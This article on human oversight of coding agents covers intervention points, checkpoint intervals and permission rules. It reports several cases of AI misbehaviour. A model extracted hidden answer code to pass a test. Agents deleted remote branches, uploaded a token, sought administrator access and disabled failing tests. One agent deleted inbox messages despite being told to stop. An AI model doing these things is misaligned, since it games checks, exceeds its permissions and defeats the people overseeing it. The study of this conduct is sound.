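# Human oversight of long-running AI agents and the problem of unpredictable intervention points

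## How a coding agent works and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step based on earlier results. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read and edit a software project's files, run commands and search the web. They can work for hours on a single instruction. Human oversight of such an agent means that a person can see what it is doing and can correct or stop it while that still makes a difference. This is fairly simple with a chatbot, because the person reads each answer before using it. It is harder with an agent, because the agent acts between answers. It may reach a decision that its user would want to make, and neither the user nor the agent can predict when.

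### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer looks after the booking system of a small hotel chain in Colorado. The system relies on an outside library to handle dates, and the library's makers have stopped supporting the old version. She gives a coding agent one instruction: upgrade the library and fix any tests that fail. (A test is a short program that checks whether some part of the system still behaves as it should.)

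The agent needs to know which version the project uses, so the model writes a request to open the file that lists the project's libraries. That request is a tool call, meaning one action by the agent, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. The model only produces text. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the call and adds the file's contents to the text that the model reads next. Using the instruction and the file, the model then requests an edit to the version number. The agent runs the installer and then the tests, and 11 of the 240 tests fail. It opens the first failing test, finds that the new version has renamed a function, replaces the old name throughout the project and runs the tests again. Now four tests fail, for a different reason.

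The agent works out this sequence as it goes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes a cycle in which the agent infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and bases the next step on what it observed. A mistake can therefore affect later steps. If the agent misreads the first error message, it repairs the wrong thing and then builds on that repair.

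Once the last four tests pass, the agent writes a summary and stops. Its work from start to stop is called a turn. A turn also ends if the agent asks a question or the developer interrupts it. The developer reads the summary, notices that the agent didn't update the documentation, and asks it to do so, which begins a second turn. All the agent's work on the upgrade, across both turns, is one run.

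The harness matters as much as the model for oversight because it holds the rules about which calls go through at once and which wait for a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task as its example, in which an agent has to add a feature to a large body of code, run the tests and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code). The harness orders the steps, validates the outputs and manages failures, and developers can improve all of that without changing the model. Two people using the same model with different harnesses may therefore have quite different chances of catching the same mistake.

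### Four places to act

Before the run starts, the developer can set limits. For example, she might let the agent edit files in the project folder freely, require it to ask before it runs a command, and give it no access to the live booking database. There is nothing to undo at this stage, but she has only the task and what she already knows about the project to go on, so she must write these rules without knowing what the agent will run into.

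During the run she can approve or refuse single actions through permission prompts, which are requests that a person allow or deny one tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's default settings are stricter than the developer's and require approval for every file write as well as every command. Before the agent runs the installer, work halts and she sees the command. If she refuses, there is no installation to undo. But she sees only the command, and its text does not show what the downloaded package will do once it is on her machine. A long upgrade can also produce dozens of prompts, and answering them wears down attention (approval fatigue). This is one reason some developers switch to an auto-approve mode, where tool calls run without a person approving each one.

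She can also interrupt. If she watches the agent work, she sees its calls in order with their results, which is much more than a prompt shows her, but most of them have already run by the time she sees them. Edits to files are easy to reverse if the project uses version control, a system that stores earlier states of the code. If a command reaches a live system, a deleted record can be restored only if someone kept a backup, and an email sent to a guest cannot be recalled. Stopping a command halfway through restructuring a database can also do harm. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Being able to interrupt the agent helps only if she is watching and recognises when to do it.

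Finally, the developer reviews the result, using the agent's summary, the test results and the diff (a line-by-line list of what changed in the files). She can reject all the changes, which restores the code to its earlier state but doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the project. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an article on OpenAI's internal use of agents, reports that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

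Passing tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR detected a higher rate of such cheating than it had in any public model on the same test setup. In the hotel project, an agent could cheat in a similar way by rewriting a test so that broken code passes. Zhu and Cai therefore want reviewers to compare the actual state of the system with what the user asked for, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

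How much a person can undo depends on where the agent acted as well as when she steps in. Zhu and Cai call this environmental coupling, and their scale runs from copies that anyone can reset, through live services, to shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to reverse. If the developer runs the whole upgrade on a copy of the booking system, and the agent has no access to live passwords, she can discard nearly everything it did even if she reviews it late.

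### Checkpoints and intervention points

A checkpoint is a place where the agent pauses for a person. An intervention point is a moment in a run when a person's decision would improve the outcome. Checkpoints often don't coincide with intervention points.

The developer's rules require her approval for every command, so she gets a prompt each time the agent tries to rerun the tests. At the ninth prompt she clicks "allow", as she did at the first eight. This prompt is a checkpoint without an intervention point, because the command is the same harmless one and her answer can't improve the upgrade, though a refusal would slow it down.

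Four of the tests failed for a different reason. The new version of the library rejects dates without a time zone, and the hotel's older bookings are all stored that way. The agent has to assume a time zone and picks UTC, the international reference time. The tests then pass because the machine that runs them is also set to UTC. But at the front desk in Colorado, a booking stored as midnight on 3 March now appears as 2 March. The choice of time zone was an intervention point, because the developer knows that every date in the system is in local hotel time and could have settled the question in ten seconds. But there was no checkpoint to make the agent pause, because the change was an ordinary edit in a folder where she had allowed edits.

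Asking her to approve that edit might not have helped either. She would have seen one added line with a time zone in it, and might well have approved it between phone calls. A checkpoint gives a person the chance to decide, but she still has to see what is at stake.

Whether a moment is an intervention point also depends on what the person knows. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, note that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Pausing for such a user creates a checkpoint but may well make the result worse. An intervention point is defined by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so the log of a run does not mark these moments. The developer in Colorado may discover hers only when a guest arrives for a room that the system had given away.

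### Five roles for the user

How often an agent pauses, and for what, depends on the part its designers leave to the user. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles, in order of rising autonomy for the agent:

- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: user and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and consults the user for expertise and preferences.
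- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to do something consequential.
- Observer: the agent makes every decision, and the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Their main claim is that the user's role is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Coding agents support this claim, since changing one setting can move the same model a long way down the list. But they fit the list imperfectly. A developer who approves every command controls single actions as an operator would, while the agent does most of the planning. A developer who lets every command run without approval is close to an observer, except that she can still interrupt and give new instructions, which the observer in this scheme cannot.

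*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Zhu and Cai are sceptical of any single scale of autonomy because they think it hides what matters most for risk, such as what the agent has permission to change and how directly its actions reach live systems. They have a point, since someone who only observes an agent in a sealed test environment runs little risk, while someone who approves the actions of an agent holding the live database password may run a lot. The five roles are still useful for the narrower question of who decides. However, Feng and colleagues leave open when an agent should consult its user, and how it can reliably know that an action is consequential enough to need approval.

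### Why long runs matter now

A review at the end would usually come soon enough if agents worked for two minutes at a time, but their tasks have become much longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure, METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information,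 puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figures also do not show how long anyone can safely leave an agent alone, since many uses demand far better than a 50% success rate, as Zhu and Cai observe. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations the models designed useful.

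The highest values are also uncertain. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then used, and the November update has since added longer tasks. Estimates below 16 hours were also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The trend looks more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

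Figures on how long agents work are scarcer, and the best available ones come from OpenAI's researchers, who are not typical users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, up from 0.5 days. By mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, so those researchers could not have watched every step. Yet OpenAI estimates, as TechRadar also reports, that the agents completed without human help only 35% of assignments that would take a person four to eight hours.

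## Why the moments that need a person are hard to predict

OpenAI's estimate that its agents complete only 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments without human help suggests that most long runs contain a moment when a person could be useful. If the developer knew beforehand when it would come, she could put a checkpoint there and go home. A short argument says that she generally can't know:

1. What an agent does later in a run depends on what it finds earlier.
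2. Whether an action needs a person depends on the circumstances and on what the user meant, as well as on the type of action.
3. So no list or timetable written before the run picks out all the moments that matter and only those.

The argument is only that a list can't both catch every moment that matters and avoid false alarms. A rule that stops the agent before every action catches all of those moments, along with hundreds that don't matter, while never stopping it avoids false alarms but catches nothing. A list that catches some of the moments may still be well worth having.

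### Later steps depend on earlier findings

In the hotel project, the time-zone problem came up only because the new library rejected the old bookings. The developer had not thought about how those bookings stored their dates, and the agent had not yet read them. In *Agent-Native Applications*, a proposal for software built around agents, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) see such unforeseen problems as the reason for using agents, since agents can deal with situations that nobody listed at the design stage. If the developer could list everything the agent would meet, she could write an ordinary program to do the upgrade.

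This premise is weaker for very repetitive tasks. Suppose the chain keeps a separate copy of the booking system for each of twelve hotels, and the agent has already upgraded eleven. The twelfth upgrade will probably go the same way, so the developer could predict quite accurately where the agent should pause. The premise holds most strongly for work that nobody has done before.

Even in new work, the user could settle some questions at the start. To test how many, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, creating 1,131 gaps. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the instructions for the database tasks and ask questions but had no access to the databases, it uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared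 with 61% when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instructions themselves.

People planted these gaps and made sure that an agent couldn't guess the answers, so we can infer little about ordinary instructions from the 11%. But the model and the gaps were the same in both conditions, so the difference in results is good evidence that the agent has to start work before it can find many of the questions worth asking.

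### The same action can be harmless or disastrous

A command that deletes everything inside a folder called "output" is routine cleanup if the agent created that folder ten minutes ago for scratch work. On another machine, "output" may be a link to storage that the whole company shares, and the same command would destroy other people's files.

Several papers on agent security build on cases like this. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) treats deleting a file as safe when the user has named that file, and as risky without authorisation or when the file is critical. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, make the same point about email, where it matters whether the user wants to clear out rubbish or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is personal or belongs to an employer. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM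 Agent Security* (2026) puts it generally: security is a relation between an action and its context, so two identical actions can differ in whether they are violations. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) lists what someone would need to ask at every step:

- Did the command come from a source with the authority to give it?
- Is the agent's overall objective one that someone has sanctioned?
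- Does this action serve the current task?
- Does information stay within the boundaries set for it?

These questions can't be answered from the text of a command alone, and only the user knows some of the answers. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user didn't intend. Deleting a branch is normal, and it would not have been misbehaviour if the instruction had meant what the agent thought it meant.

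The type of action and its target are sometimes enough to show that a person is needed. Hardly any developer would want an agent to wipe the live booking database without asking, whatever the context, because the possible harm is so large and the legitimate occasions are so rare. But most of a coding agent's work consists of less extreme actions, such as deletions, uploads and edits, and whether those need a person depends on context.

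One response is to write the rules later, when more of the context is known. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose a system that generates a security policy for each task, in a form a person can check. By then the user has said what she wants, but the agent hasn't yet read the files. Generated policies are also not very stable. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* compared policies across repeated generations and found an average similarity of about 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

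### What a list written beforehand leaves out

A timetable will put pauses in the wrong places if later steps depend on earlier findings. If context decides which actions matter, a list of action types will stop harmless ones and let harmful ones through. Some rules may still work, because a rule can include conditions. "Ask before deleting anything outside the project folder" would protect the shared storage if the harness checks where links lead. But the rule's author has to foresee the circumstance and describe it in terms that software can test. The developer in Colorado could have written "ask before assuming a time zone", but she would only have thought of it after the guest arrived.

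Even after a run has ended, people agree poorly on when someone should have stepped in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same written guidelines and the record of a 56-action run in which an agent fixed a bug in an astronomy library. They marked the actions at which someone should have intervened. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, with none common to all three. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

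This is a single run, and the agent eventually fixed the bug. The guidelines also asked about fairly subtle signs of trouble, such as narrow fixes for a structural problem. The annotators would presumably have agreed much more about a command that was about to erase a shared disk. But if three people with the whole record can't agree on where the agent needed help, it is hard to see how one person could list those places in advance.

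A record also leaves out what would have happened if someone had stepped in. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) points out that an intervention changes the agent's later actions and even the later opportunities to intervene, so observed runs alone can't establish its effect. It proposes an experiment in which the harness randomly decides whether to intervene at each eligible point, and researchers compare the outcomes. This could show that interventions help on average before a certain type of tool call, or after repeated failures. The developer could use such averages to improve a list of points for intervention, but not to determine which of tonight's forty edits to look at.

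### Three sources of unpredictability

In the examples so far, the need for a person most often arises from ambiguity that surfaces mid-task. This is hard to notice because the agent fills the gap with a plausible assumption and carries on, and the resulting edit looks like all the others.

Obstacles are different because they leave a visible trace, such as an error message or a refused command. But an agent may treat the obstacle as part of the task and exceed its authority to get round it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Stop* by planting faults in software repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In one run, the source folder was read-only and belonged to the machine's administrator. Within five steps, the agent had seen its edit fail, checked who owned the folder and been refused when it asked to change the permissions. This was enough to show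 that only someone with higher privileges could help. The agent went on to retry the edit, try to gain administrator access and disable the failing test, until it used up its 80 allowed steps.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models through 19,371 such runs. Where the fault required outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third it still carried on until its steps ran out. Every unsafe request they detected, such as guessing a password or reading protected credentials, came after the agent had that evidence. So each of these runs had a point at which the agent should have asked a person for help. That point came after seven or eight steps on average, but it varied with when the agent ran into the fault, so Chen and colleagues could not use a fixed step number to judge whether an agent had stopped in time. They could locate it because they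 had planted the fault and written down what would count as sufficient evidence. A developer whose agent meets an unplanned fault has no such description.

The third source is harm that appears only when several steps are combined. To reproduce the time-zone error, the hotel agent might copy a few real bookings into a test file, which is reasonable on the developer's own machine. An hour later it might share the project's test folder with an outside contractor, which is reasonable if the folder holds only tests. Together, the two steps give the contractor guests' names and travel dates. A person reviewing either step alone would probably have approved it.

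### The arithmetic of rare moments

Suppose that 1 action in 200 needs a person, and that each action has this same chance regardless of what came before. A run of 400 actions will contain two such moments on average, but the number will vary from run to run. The chance of none is 0.995^400, or about 13.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 86.5%. The chance of more than one is about 59%.

The first moment that needs a person comes at action 200 on average, but that average is a poor guide to when the developer should be at her desk. Half of all first moments come by action 139. One in ten comes by about action 21, and another one in ten comes after about action 460, when a 400-action run would already be over. Waiting doesn't make the first moment easier to predict. After 300 actions without one, the average wait is still another 200 actions.

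If the developer checks in after every 50th action, she will typically discover a moment that needed her about 25 actions late. To be sure of deciding before such an action takes place, she would have to approve all 400 actions to catch about two.

The calculation assumes that whether one action needs a person is independent of whether the next one does. Real errors probably come in clusters, because one mistake can lead to the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) looked for such clustering in records of coding agents by comparing two statistical models. The first predicted errors from the project and how long the session had lasted, and the second also used the timing of earlier errors. On 78 sessions that neither model had seen, which contained 52 errors in total, the second model predicted the timing of errors better. The gain was modest, equivalent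 to a likelihood about a fifth higher for each error. A second dataset, of 950 runs on tasks with conflicting goals, gave a similar result.

Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and the error labels provisional. The pattern could also arise because some sessions are harder than others, in which case early errors would be a sign of a difficult task rather than the cause of later errors. Not every error needs a person, since agents correct many of their own.

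Clustering, whatever its cause, makes a run much less likely to need a person at all. If the average stays at 1 action in 200 but the moments come in bursts of four, a new burst starts about once in 800 actions, and the chance that a 400-action run contains any of these moments falls from 86% to about 39%. Most runs then need nobody, while the rest tend to need someone repeatedly. The first sign of trouble therefore gives the developer a reason to stay and watch, but clustering doesn't help her foresee it.

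### A stalled night and a wrong guess

Suppose the developer starts the upgrade at six in the evening with the default settings and leaves. At twenty past six, the agent asks for permission to run the installer. She sees the request at eight the next morning and approves it in two seconds, after the agent has waited for 13 hours and 40 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that with these settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

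If the agent doesn't stop, it may spend the night building on a mistake. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they took 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information and supplied it at different points, from 10% of the way through the run to 90%. On one set of tasks, when the goal was unclear, agents that never received the information succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. Receiving it at the 10% mark raised the success rate to 78%, almost as high as when agents had it from the start. Receiving it at 30% gave a success rate of 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped.

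Those tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" meant the first or second action. The same proportions may not apply to a 400-action run, where 10% would be action 40. The more dependable finding is that the deadline for an answer depends on what information is missing. When agents didn't know which data to use, an answer still helped slightly at the halfway point. In code repair tasks that left out a rule the agent had to follow, an answer helped even at 90%. So a person can't predict how long she will have to answer a question without knowing what it will be about.

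Some mistakes take effect before anyone can stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents by how the interaction between person and agent failed. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, in some cases because the agent completed something consequential without pausing for approval. A collection of incidents can't show how often this happens across all runs, but it does show why a wrong guess can be worse than a stall. A stall wastes at most the hours until somebody comes back, while a wrong guess that reaches a live system can do permanent damage.

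### What can be specified beforehand

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more optimistic about planning. Its companion report on agents calls for a person to decide at "defined intervention points" (checkpoints, in the terms used here), chosen according to how risky, sensitive and hard to undo an action is. Because people can't approve every action in a long run, the Consensus combines these points with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. It would also relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

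This is right for known irreversible actions, and the argument from premises doesn't count against it. The developer can't predict whether or when the agent will try to email a guest, charge a card or delete live bookings, but she doesn't need to, because the harness can hold any such action when the agent attempts it. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a similar rule: irreversible actions always need approval and reversible ones generally don't. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing such checkpoints into the application's specification and enforcing them outside the agent, so that they don't depend on the agent's own restraint. Some of these pauses will be unnecessary, but that matters little if a run has only a few.

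The approach works only for actions that someone can name and the harness can recognise. For example, an agent may write a script that sends emails and then run it with the same sort of command it uses for tests. The Singapore Consensus also draws on a government framework that lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. A developer can write down irreversible actions and her own boundaries before the run, but someone or something has to recognise outlier behaviour and many high-stakes decisions during the run.

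Reversibility can also mislead, because it depends on what happens after the action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent from Lovable, a company whose product builds applications, that wrote an inverted login check, which admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. Anyone could have undone this ordinary edit in a minute, but more than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Requiring approval before publication would have created a pause, but the reviewer would still have had to notice the inverted check among everything else the agent had written.

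The choice of time zone in the hotel project falls into the same gap. It was a small, reversible edit in a permitted folder, and it mattered because of a fact about the business that appeared nowhere in the code. Questions about what the user meant, new ways around an unexpected obstacle and harm from combined steps are hard to list in advance for this reason, so someone or something has to notice them during the run.

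## Checkpoints and rules set before the run begins

The developer can't predict when the upgrade will require her input, but she can decide beforehand when the agent must pause. She can stop it at regular intervals, such as after every 20 actions, and review what it has done. Or she can write a standing rule, such as "always ask before sending anything outside the company", which stops the agent only when it attempts that kind of action.

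### Choosing an interval

Frequent checks take up the developer's time, but if checks are rare, the agent can build on a mistake for longer and have more work to redo. In a simple model of this tradeoff, let c be the time one check takes, e the chance that the agent makes a mistake at a given step, r the time it takes to redo one step, and k the number of steps between checks.

Each check covers k steps, so checking costs c/k per step. A mistake is equally likely anywhere between two checks, so by the time the developer finds it the agent has taken about k/2 steps since making it, and redoing those takes r·k/2. Since the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the total cost per step is

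c/k + e·r·k/2

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises, so the sum is smallest where its slope, −c/k² + e·r/2, is zero. This happens at k = √(2c/(e·r)). If a check takes 1 minute, the agent errs once in 100 steps and redoing a step takes half a minute, then k = √400 = 20, or a check every 20 steps. Over a 400-step run, she would spend 20 minutes on checks and the agent would spend about 20 minutes on rework.

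These numbers are illustrative, but a rough estimate of the real ones is usually good enough. Checking every 10 steps or every 40 is only 25% worse than checking every 20. Because of the square root, a developer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of four sets an interval only twice as long as it should be.

Supercomputers save a copy of their state at intervals so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last copy, and computer engineers have used the same formula to set the interval since 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation, in which a machine that fails once an hour and needs one second to save should save about every 1.4 minutes. The derivation assumes that the machine detects a failure quickly. An agent's mistakes are more like silent errors, which are found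 only when someone or something looks for them. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proposes verifying the state just before saving it, so that there is always a correct copy to return to. The developer could do the same by saving a version of the code each time she has checked it. If she can't tell where the mistake began and has to discard everything since the last saved version, the average loss doubles and the best interval falls from 20 steps to about 14.

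The model also assumes that every check finds the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, since reading every changed branch and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve". If each check catches a mistake only half the time, the mistake survives one extra interval on average, and the best k drops to between 11 and 12. Even this estimate is optimistic, because someone who overlooked the time zone once would probably overlook it again.

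The best interval also varies from run to run. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one AI model inspect a coding agent's work and give it advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps on 300 software repair tasks. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed without advice, it solved 23.9% with advice every 3 steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. Of the 145 it had solved alone, it solved at least 88% again at every interval, so the extra inspections on those tasks mostly added cost.

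The inspecting model was stronger than the agent, so some of the benefit may have come from the inspector's skill at the task, and a person's checks might have a different effect. Nobody knows before a run which group it will fall into, so Wang and colleagues adjust the interval between inspections as the run goes on. They lengthen it when an inspection finds nothing serious and reset it when one finds a serious problem, which suits errors that come in clusters.

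### How people check and correct an agent

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model from observation and then tested it on people. They first watched eight participants use three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. For most of the session, participants saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this.

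When something went wrong, participants generally went through four stages. They compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation), read the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two of these involved a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, so it was unclear whether the agent had made a mistake. The other three came from Overcooked, a cooking game, where participants saw an unexpected result but assumed the agent would correct itself, and so missed where the error began.

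The scheduling model treats a task as a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of success. Once a step fails, all later steps count as wrong until someone corrects it. After each step, the software either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check. If the user last checked at step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error)·T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m)·[diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m−1)]

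The sum runs over every step m between i and j where the first error could have occurred. The diagnosis time covers the steps up to m, and the redo time covers those from m to j. T\* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The program starts from the last step, where a check is required, and works backwards, choosing the best next check for each possible starting point.

Unlike the square-root formula, this method can space checks unevenly. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, it placed more checks around those four. When every step was 99% reliable, it used only the check at the end. If a check and a redone step each take 10 seconds, as they did in that case, the square-root formula gives a similar result, with an interval of 14 steps.

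Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played Overcooked (16 steps). Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error in each of these six trials, such as a tomato in place of an onion, and added a seventh trial without one so that participants couldn't be sure a trial contained an error.

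Trials took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 seconds without, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants checked more often, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to think about, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little to redo. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. One participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until trust had developed.

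This is good evidence that a few checks along the way are better than none when errors are common and easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence for the model's placement of those checks, because no participant tried evenly spaced ones. In a simulation, however, Zhou and colleagues' schedule did slightly better than the best schedule of randomly placed checks.

The tasks also differ from a long coding run in ways that affect the answer. They lasted about four minutes, each step failed 7% to 12.5% of the time, and every error had a clear right answer. Participants had nothing else to do, so a check took only the seconds they spent on it. But if the developer goes home at six and an evening pause means waiting 13 hours and 40 minutes for her, then c is 820 minutes and the simple formula gives an interval of about 570 steps, more than the whole 400-step run. The formula isn't accurate for intervals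 that long, but she should still let the agent finish and review the work in the morning if all of it is reversible.

### Losses that no rework repairs

That advice would be reckless if the agent could email guests. Suppose it sends 300 of them the wrong arrival date at step 7, and the developer doesn't find out until she checks at step 20. The agent can correct its code and send an apology, but redoing the steps won't unsend the original emails.

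To include such mistakes in the model, let q be the chance of one at each step and L the loss it causes. The cost per step becomes c/k + e·r·k/2 + q·L. The last term doesn't contain k, so the best interval is still 20 steps, whether L is ten minutes spent apologising or the end of the business. The model fails here because the interval it gives depends only on losses that an earlier check could have reduced. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which is about how often an organisation should re-evaluate its agents, similarly proves that an evaluation is worth nothing if repair can't respond to what it reveals.

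In an intermediate case, damage builds up over time. If the agent sends the emails one by one, a check can still prevent the rest, and checking more often helps. But a single irreversible act has to be checked beforehand, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the act and hardly at all on how long ago the last check was. If 1 email in 50 is wrong and a wrong one does harm equivalent to losing 100 minutes, reading each email before it goes out saves up to 2 minutes per email on average, which justifies a 1-minute check. Zhou and colleagues, whose model counts only time, suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

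### Standing rules and how software enforces them

A standing rule requires a check before the agent acts. The agent's maker can write the rule. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser. With the later model GPT-5.4, developers could set their own confirmation policies to suit their tolerance for risk, according to IT Brief UK. Users can also write rules themselves, such as those that coding tools let them set for particular commands and folders.

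A rule that exists only as an instruction to the agent is weak. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

Software outside the agent can enforce a rule more reliably, provided it recognises the actions that the rule covers. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation on 120 tools, a rule that banned one type of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it shouldn't have. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced the share of tools wrongly allowed to 11% but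 raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these aren't error rates for everyday use. The program classifies a tool only by its name and description, not by the details of each call, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a versatile tool from a dangerous one.

Some mistakes don't match any rule. When Wang and colleagues ran a monitor with preset rules on their 300 repair tasks, 35 of the 152 failures triggered no rule. In those runs the agent had typically changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem.

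### One simulated day under three systems

Yan also tested whether ordinary people are better protected when they write the rules themselves. The study recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions. They supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

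One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed each action beforehand, letting 8 through and referring 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions. The third group began by setting rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Yan set the category of every action by hand, so errors in the sorting program did not affect the results.

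| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | Participant writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
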